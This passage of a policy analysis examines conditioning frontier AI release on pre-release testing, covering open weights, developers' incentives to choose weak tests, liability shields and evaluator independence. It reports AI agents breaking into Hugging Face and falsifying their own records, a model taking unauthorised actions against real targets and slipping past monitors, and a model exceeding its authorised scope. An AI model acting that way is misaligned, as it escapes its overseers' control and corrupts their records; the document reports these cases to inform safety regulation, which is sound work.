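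Incident reporting could fill part of this gap, depending on how an incident is defined. Under Anthropic's proposal, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not have counted on that ground. It might still have counted because some of the agents falsified parts of their own records, but only if this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives bill avoids this problem by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

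### Published weights

Nobody can practically recall published weights, so nearly all the protection a release condition provides against the risks of open models has to come before publication. Chemical restrictions have a similar problem with products already in people's homes, but existing stocks of a solvent run out, whereas copies of model weights can be kept indefinitely.

Pre-release tests therefore have to be more reliable for open weights. Suppose evaluators miss a dangerous ability and somebody discovers it three months after launch. If the developer hosts the model, it can add safeguards then, so the public is exposed for about three months. If the weights are public, the exposure lasts as long as they remain useful to attackers, say 24 months. A test that misses 40% of dangerous hosted models allows an average of 1.2 months of exposure per dangerous model (0.4 × 3). A test for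 open weights could miss only 5% of dangerous models to keep the same average (0.05 × 24).

Open models also need different tests. Since users can remove their safeguards, evaluators should retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, measure what it can then do, and allow for better tools in future. Almost three months after GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI found out what it could do to AISI's hardest simulated network. OpenAI could still change the model's safeguards at that point, but a developer that had published the weights could only have warned people.

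A release condition should take the benefits of openness into account. Independent researchers can inspect an open model's internal workings without asking permission, and organisations that can't send their data to an AI company can run the model on their own computers. Open models have usually been weaker than the best hosted ones, so officials may have several months of experience with a comparable hosted model before they have to judge an open one. They could learn something from this about which abilities criminals use, but very little about how a model behaves once its safeguards are gone.

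### Developers and users abroad

The time officials have depends on the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that the leading Chinese models had trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates predate most of the models discussed here, and they measure general ability, so the gap in hacking or biology could be quite different. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to soon match the capabilities behind the July break-ins.

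A release condition can apply to foreign companies. The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and its exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. But enforcement is easier against a company with local customers, offices or bank accounts. Under REACH, a European importer normally has to register a foreign chemical, so the authorities have someone in the EU they can act against. When a person downloads weights from a foreign website, there is no importer. The government could order local hosting sites and cloud companies not to offer the model, which would keep most businesses from using it but wouldn't stop a determined criminal.

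A condition on market release may not protect a country from attackers abroad. Someone outside France could use an open model to attack a French hospital even if nobody had ever offered the model in France. An import ban on a chemical, by contrast, protects people at home from most of the harm because the chemical has to reach its victims physically.

A national rule could still give defenders some time. If it led domestic developers to put strong safeguards on a model that was unusually good at hacking, criminals might have to wait three to seven months for an open model of similar ability. Software companies could use those months to repair flaws, as Anthropic's partners did in the nine weeks before Anthropic released the successors to Mythos Preview. The delay would help only defenders who used it, so a hospital that takes a year to update its software would gain nothing.

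### Duties that start before release

A law could cover the earlier stages by attaching duties to training or internal use, as Amodei proposed in November. A full approval rule would be difficult to apply at the start of training, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and companies train many experimental models that never amount to much. Lighter duties could depend on a model's measured ability instead of its planned use. OpenAI has adopted an internal rule of this kind since the break-in. It monitors the written reasoning of any model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A law could require the same of every developer before release.

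Outside assessment of internal models is also practical. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. But they took part voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

Lawmakers could also regulate the security of the tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, though this estimate benefits from hindsight. Anthropic found that its new monitors for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led them to treat the events as unreal. Tests therefore need proper isolation as well as monitoring.

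But complete isolation makes tests less realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real targets after AISI had deliberately given it internet access. AISI then decided to run future evaluations without a connection, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*. Lahav argues that controlled internet access may be the best way to test some hacking abilities, and Bloomberg reports that AISI has argued the same. A regulator could allow such access for specific tests if somebody watched them live and could stop them.

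Security rules would have to cover contractors too. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to an outside company mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer could hand over a version without safeguards before any release duty applied. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators with such access to maintain security in proportion to the damage the model could do if misused.

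METR has called for independent investigations after serious incidents, which would take place whether or not the model was on sale. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A regulator could use the findings to improve the tests it required for later models, including models from companies that had not had an incident.

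A release condition would still apply when a model goes from a company's own staff to millions of outside users, and none of these other duties would replace it. But test security should probably come first. It is cheap compared with a licensing system, and Lahav says Irregular fixed its configuration problem within a day. If a government made evaluation compulsory before making it secure, companies would have to run more of the kind of tests that went wrong in 2026.

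## Effects on developers' willingness to test, and the costs

Requiring evaluation before release gives a company a strong reason to test its model. But the company still does better if the tests find no problems, so it may look for the weakest tests the law accepts.

### Why ignorance can pay

Legal scholars have studied this problem in chemicals. In 1989 Mary Lyndon proposed in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* that laws could produce better and more abundant data if they paid more attention to the economics of research. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, uses Lyndon's analysis to explain why manufacturers avoid studying the long-term safety of their products:

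- Safety research is expensive and often inconclusive.
- Customers can't easily check a company's safety claims or compare them with a competitor's, so good results bring in few extra sales.
- A clean study in rats rules out only a few kinds of harm, while a study that finds cancer hurts the product even if nobody knows whether people are at risk.

Liability makes this worse because someone who sues over a toxic product normally has to prove that it caused the injury, which is hard if the manufacturer never studied it. One of Wagner's examples is the Dalkon Shield, a 1970s contraceptive device. A Kansas court cited evidence that its maker, A.H. Robins, had dropped or concealed studies with unfavourable results and burned hundreds of documents.

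Sometimes the missing research would have been quick. Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons between 1975 and 1980, but by the time of a later trial it still had not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. When toxic shock syndrome spread among tampon users in 1980, government scientists isolated the cause within three to four weeks of starting their second study.

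Testing too little can also hurt a company in court. Merrell Dow did little testing of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and lost early lawsuits over birth defects partly for that reason. Later research suggested that the drug caused such defects extremely rarely, if at all.

Regulators can also reward ignorance. The US law that makes factories report their toxic releases applies only to chemicals that the Environmental Protection Agency has listed, and the agency needs evidence of harm to list one. In 1997 a federal appeals court threw out one listing because the only two studies of the chemical were poorly documented Soviet work from the 1960s. Factories that released the chemical did not have to report it because nobody had done better research.

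This theory only partly fits AI developers. A hacking test also shows customers that a model is good at programming, so its results can help sales in a way that a rat study can't. Developers have also published results that embarrass them, including break-ins by their models during testing. But tests of safeguards or misbehaviour have less commercial value. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that developers have an incentive to suppress records of dangers unless they have a duty to document them. An engineer's email about a possible design fault, for example, could later help an opposing lawyer.

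*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies and insurers suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A duty to publish wouldn't solve this by itself because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, developers can disclose only what they know.

### A worked example

Suppose a company expects to earn 100 from releasing a model, and a test costs 2. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the company discovers the danger, it expects to lose 40 through safeguards, delay and lost sales. If it doesn't, it expects to pay only 30 in liability, since the harm may never happen and victims may be unable to prove their case.

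Without a release condition, the company's two main options are worth:

- no test: 100 − 0.1 × 30 = 97
- a perfect test: 100 − 2 − 0.1 × 40 = 94

The company is therefore better off by 3 if it doesn't test, but the public may be much worse off. If an undiscovered danger would cause damage of 200, a perfect test followed by effective safeguards would reduce expected damage by 20 (0.1 × 200).

With a release condition, a company that doesn't test gets 0, because it can't release the model. It will therefore run a perfect test if required to, and would do so even if the test cost 95. In this sense the condition solves the problem that Lyndon and Wagner describe.

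But most tests miss some dangers. If a test catches a share *s* of them, the company's payoff is

100 − 2 − 0.1 × [40*s* + 30(1 − *s*)] = 95 − *s*.

A useless test (*s* = 0) is worth 95 to the company and a perfect one (*s* = 1) is worth 94, so the company prefers the weakest test the law allows. The gap is small, but stronger tests usually also cost more and take longer, which would widen it.

The company's preference depends on what else the law does with the results.

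| What the law adds to the condition | Company's payoff | Test it prefers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 95 − *s* | The weakest |
| The company may not release a model if it finds a danger, so it loses the full 100 | 95 − 7*s* | The weakest |
| Passing the test removes all liability | 98 − 4*s* | The weakest |
| A missed danger brings an extra expected penalty of 20 | 93 + *s* | The strongest |
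| A danger that the company finds and reports costs it 20 instead of 40 | 95 + *s* | The strongest |

Under a strict approval rule, a company has seven times as much incentive to prefer a weak test as it does under the testing condition alone. The rule still keeps a dangerous model off the market if the test detects the danger. But a government that intends to refuse models needs much tighter control over the tests than one that only wants to see the results.

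The incentive to choose a weak test is largest for companies that already suspect their model is dangerous. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its model is dangerous, and that discovering the danger would end the release. A perfect test is then worth 8 to the company (98 − 0.9 × 100), while a test that catches only 40% of dangers is worth about 46.

### Making weak tests less attractive

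The simplest remedy is a minimum standard. If the law accepted only tests that catch at least 80% of dangers, the company would still earn 94.2 by complying and nothing by refusing. Wagner recommends requiring companies to produce data before they can operate, in cases where officials can specify the requirements precisely and leave little room to manipulate the results. Her template is the US pesticide law, which sets out a core list of more than a hundred studies.

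Frontier AI has no such list, and even with a good list, someone has to check the work, as REACH's many deficient dossiers show. The standard also has to cover how many times a company may run a test. If a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, the model has a 20% chance of passing a single run. If the company can run the test five times and submit only a passing result, that chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5), assuming the runs are independent.

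A law could prevent this by requiring companies to register tests in advance and submit every result. Enforcement would depend partly on employees reporting tests that their company had hidden. Anthropic proposes banning intentionally false or misleading statements about required evaluations and protecting staff who report concerns. Wagner proposes penalising companies that conceal health and safety information.

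Independent evaluators take the choice of test away from the company, but they help less if the company can choose the evaluator. Under the approval rule in the table, the company is left with 88.7 if its evaluator catches 90% of dangers and 92.2 if it catches 40%, so it would pay up to 3.5 more for the lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests having government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and says highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random.

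Penalties for poor evidence can reverse the preference for weak tests. In the example, this takes an expected penalty of more than 10 for a missed danger. If only one missed danger in four is discovered, the actual penalty has to exceed 40. A release condition makes penalties more effective. Without one, the expected penalty would have to exceed 30 before the company chose a perfect test over none, because skipping the test would also save the company the cost of testing.

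Punishing every missed danger would be unfair, since even careful evaluators miss some. A law could instead penalise companies that skipped methods other developers routinely use or ignored warning signs in their own results. Officials would then have to examine the evidence closely after something went wrong, which would require some of the same experts needed for reviews before release.

Wagner proposes "penalty defaults", a term from contract law, for cases where officials can't specify the tests in advance. The regulator assumes the worst about a product and relaxes the restrictions as the company produces credible evidence that the risk is lower. For AI, the default could limit an untested model to vetted customers. If that limited release were worth 60 and a full release 100, the company could gain up to 40 by showing that its model was safer than assumed. It might also invent better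 tests than a regulator would have thought to require. But the company would still want favorable results, so somebody would have to judge whether its evidence was credible.

All of these remedies work only for the risks the law covers. A company that must test for hacking and biological weapons still has little reason to study whether its chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. After release, a company that does new research on an old danger also risks losing a product it is already selling. A release condition therefore needs a continuing duty to investigate, or companies will again benefit from ignorance once the model is released.

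### Should passing protect a developer from lawsuits?

Developers have a reasonable case for some legal protection. A company that has done everything the government asked may find it unfair when a jury decides in hindsight that it should have done more. Protection would also reward companies for going through expensive tests.

In American law, whether federal approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits can depend on the kind of medical product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over the warnings on an approved drug.

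In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for the largest disasters. According to Fortune (2026), these are cases in which a model kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Tolomia (2026) explains in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that the shield would cover only companies that had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

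Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, a policy official at the company, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That somewhat overstates the protection, since reckless companies would get none. But oddly, people could still sue a merely careless company over a mistake that injured 50 people, but not over the same mistake if it injured 500.

The shield would also reward publication more than good testing. A company could qualify by publishing an honest report about a weak test, unless a court decided that choosing such a test was reckless. PPC Land reports a further exception: a developer wouldn't need a safety and security protocol for a new model if it didn't "reasonably foresee any material difference" from one that had already been evaluated. A company would foresee fewer differences if it looked for them less carefully.

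Two months later, OpenAI's blueprint rejected blanket protection for severe harms but left the details open. Because the Illinois shield has conditions, the two positions may be compatible, and the blueprint leaves room for a similar shield in federal law.

Anthropic says that complying with a federal regime shouldn't by itself give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. A court could presumably still consider good test evidence when deciding whether the company had been careful.

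An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from lawsuits over models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Another version, reproduced by Plural Policy, gave the developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim showed otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI safety risks.

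The worked example shows why immunity is risky. A company that passes a weak test would not be liable for the dangers the test missed, so its payoff becomes 98 − 4*s*. If a presumption of care halved the expected liability instead, the payoff would be 96.5 − 2.5*s*, and the company would still prefer a weak test, though less strongly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification, which it calls a cruder proxy for liability insurance. An insurer has much more reason than a certifier to ask for better tests, because only the insurer has to pay for the dangers they miss.

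Lawmakers could protect the reporting of bad results instead. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours to encourage developers to disclose risks early enough for others to act. They also favoured giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. In the example, the company prefers the strongest test if protection reduces the cost of a discovered danger from 40 to 20.

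Such a safe harbour would need limits, because a company could otherwise report a danger, do nothing about it and avoid responsibility. The law could bar officials from fining a company for a problem that it reports promptly and then fixes, but still let victims sue if it doesn't fix the problem. This would protect companies that look for dangers and act on them, which ordinary liability can discourage them from doing.

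### Two voluntary decisions

Companies can also make test results a condition of their own releases. Two decisions in 2026 suggest different conclusions about how well this works.

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments as its models improve. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

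The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and OpenAI held it back although no law required it to.

Anthropic's decision shows how competition weakens a voluntary condition. Suppose a pause would cost a company 30 units if its rivals kept going and took its customers, but only 5 if everyone had to pause. If the company expected the pause to prevent 10 units of damage to its own business, it would refuse to pause alone but might welcome a law that applied to everyone. This may help explain how Anthropic could drop its pledge in February and propose binding rules in June.

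OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes act on bad results without being forced to. But the decision came about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Another serious incident would have brought lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so ignoring a danger probably looked much riskier to the company than it had in the spring. A company under less scrutiny might have released the same model. Outsiders also learn of a shelved model only if the company or a journalist reveals it, so they can't tell how often developers get similar results and release the model anyway.

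### What a condition would cost

Delay may cost the company more than the tests do. If a model earns 100 evenly over a year and a newer one then replaces it, a 30-day wait costs about 8, four times the price of the test in the example. The public also has to wait for better software, medical research or security tools.

Users can keep using the previous model during a delay, so they lose only the difference in value between the old model and the new one. If that difference is worth $300 million a month, a one-month delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.03 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so this calculation can't settle the argument, but it does show that people may disagree about delay because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

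Drug regulation shows how expensive testing can become. Wagner cites an estimate from the early 1990s that testing a single drug cost $231 million. Yet a 2002 study found that 20% of new drugs turned out within 25 years to have serious or life-threatening effects that were unknown or undisclosed at approval. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable AI models at over $100 million in 2024, so adding $231 million of testing could have more than tripled the cost of such a model. The tests described earlier cost far less, but an approval system could require many more of them. *Certified Safe* lists keeping this overhead down as one of the five main challenges for approval regulation.

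Testing costs also favour large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million spends 4%. Khan, who annotated OpenAI's blueprint, says the blueprint's requirements would act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. Established companies can also reuse evidence from models that evaluators have already tested, which newcomers don't have.

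A testing requirement would prevent some models from being released. If a niche model is worth only 5 to its developer, releasing it untested yields 2 in the worked example, while a perfect test lowers the payoff to −1. The developer would abandon the model despite a 90% chance that it was safe. Wagner quotes a defence of this effect from chemical law, which is that companies will drop marginally useful products rather than pay for research. That reasoning is sensible for a pesticide similar to many others, but less so for a small company's first model.

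The usual response to concerns about the cost of evaluations is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending thresholds would do this, but a small company with an unusually efficient model could then release something dangerous without testing it. Public funding for evaluations would address the cost more directly and keep such models subject to the testing requirement.

Moving the burden to companies that build products on frontier models could make those products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model. In some cases, a weak safety requirement that applied only to the specialist made the final product less safe than no requirement would have. This is probably because the developer left more of the safety work to the specialist. The result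 is theoretical, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

The evaluators may also come under the developers' influence. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so an evaluator that earned the same amount from each would lose a fifth of its income if one left. She suggests rotating evaluators or having someone other than the developers choose them, and Anthropic suggests paying them from a common fund. Khan also argues that with so few developers, a government agency could evaluate the models itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of certified assessors.

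But a government evaluator would have to hire people from the same few companies, and some of those people would hope to return. Recusal rules and cooling-off periods would help, though they would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Khan would let companies contribute to the test methods, but the public body would publish the methods, have them independently checked and keep the final say.

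Khan expects a shortage of experts to limit CAISI more than the cost of running models. If five developers each released seven main models a year, about as often as OpenAI did until April 2026, a budget of $100 million a year would provide about $2.9 million per model. OpenAI recommends faster hiring procedures, but these don't close the pay gap between the government and AI companies. Khan also worries that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI build several new functions at once, including evaluating models, setting standards and certifying private assessors, which all need the same experts. Introducing these functions one at a time, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce the strain but leave some models without a thorough review for longer.

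Finally, officials could use a release condition to punish a company they disliked or help one they favoured. A government can do this without a release condition, since the suspension of Claude Fable 5 relied on export controls. Anthropic would require the agency to hold all equally capable models to the same standards. Khan points out that US agencies setting binding requirements normally have to invite public comments and give reasons for each change. That makes it harder for officials to write a rule aimed at one company, or for a company to rewrite the rules in private.

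These safeguards would make a release condition harder to abuse than a power officials can use without published criteria. But they would do little good if officials could still use export law to block a model that had passed every required test. The FRONTIER Act would only partly prevent such blocks.
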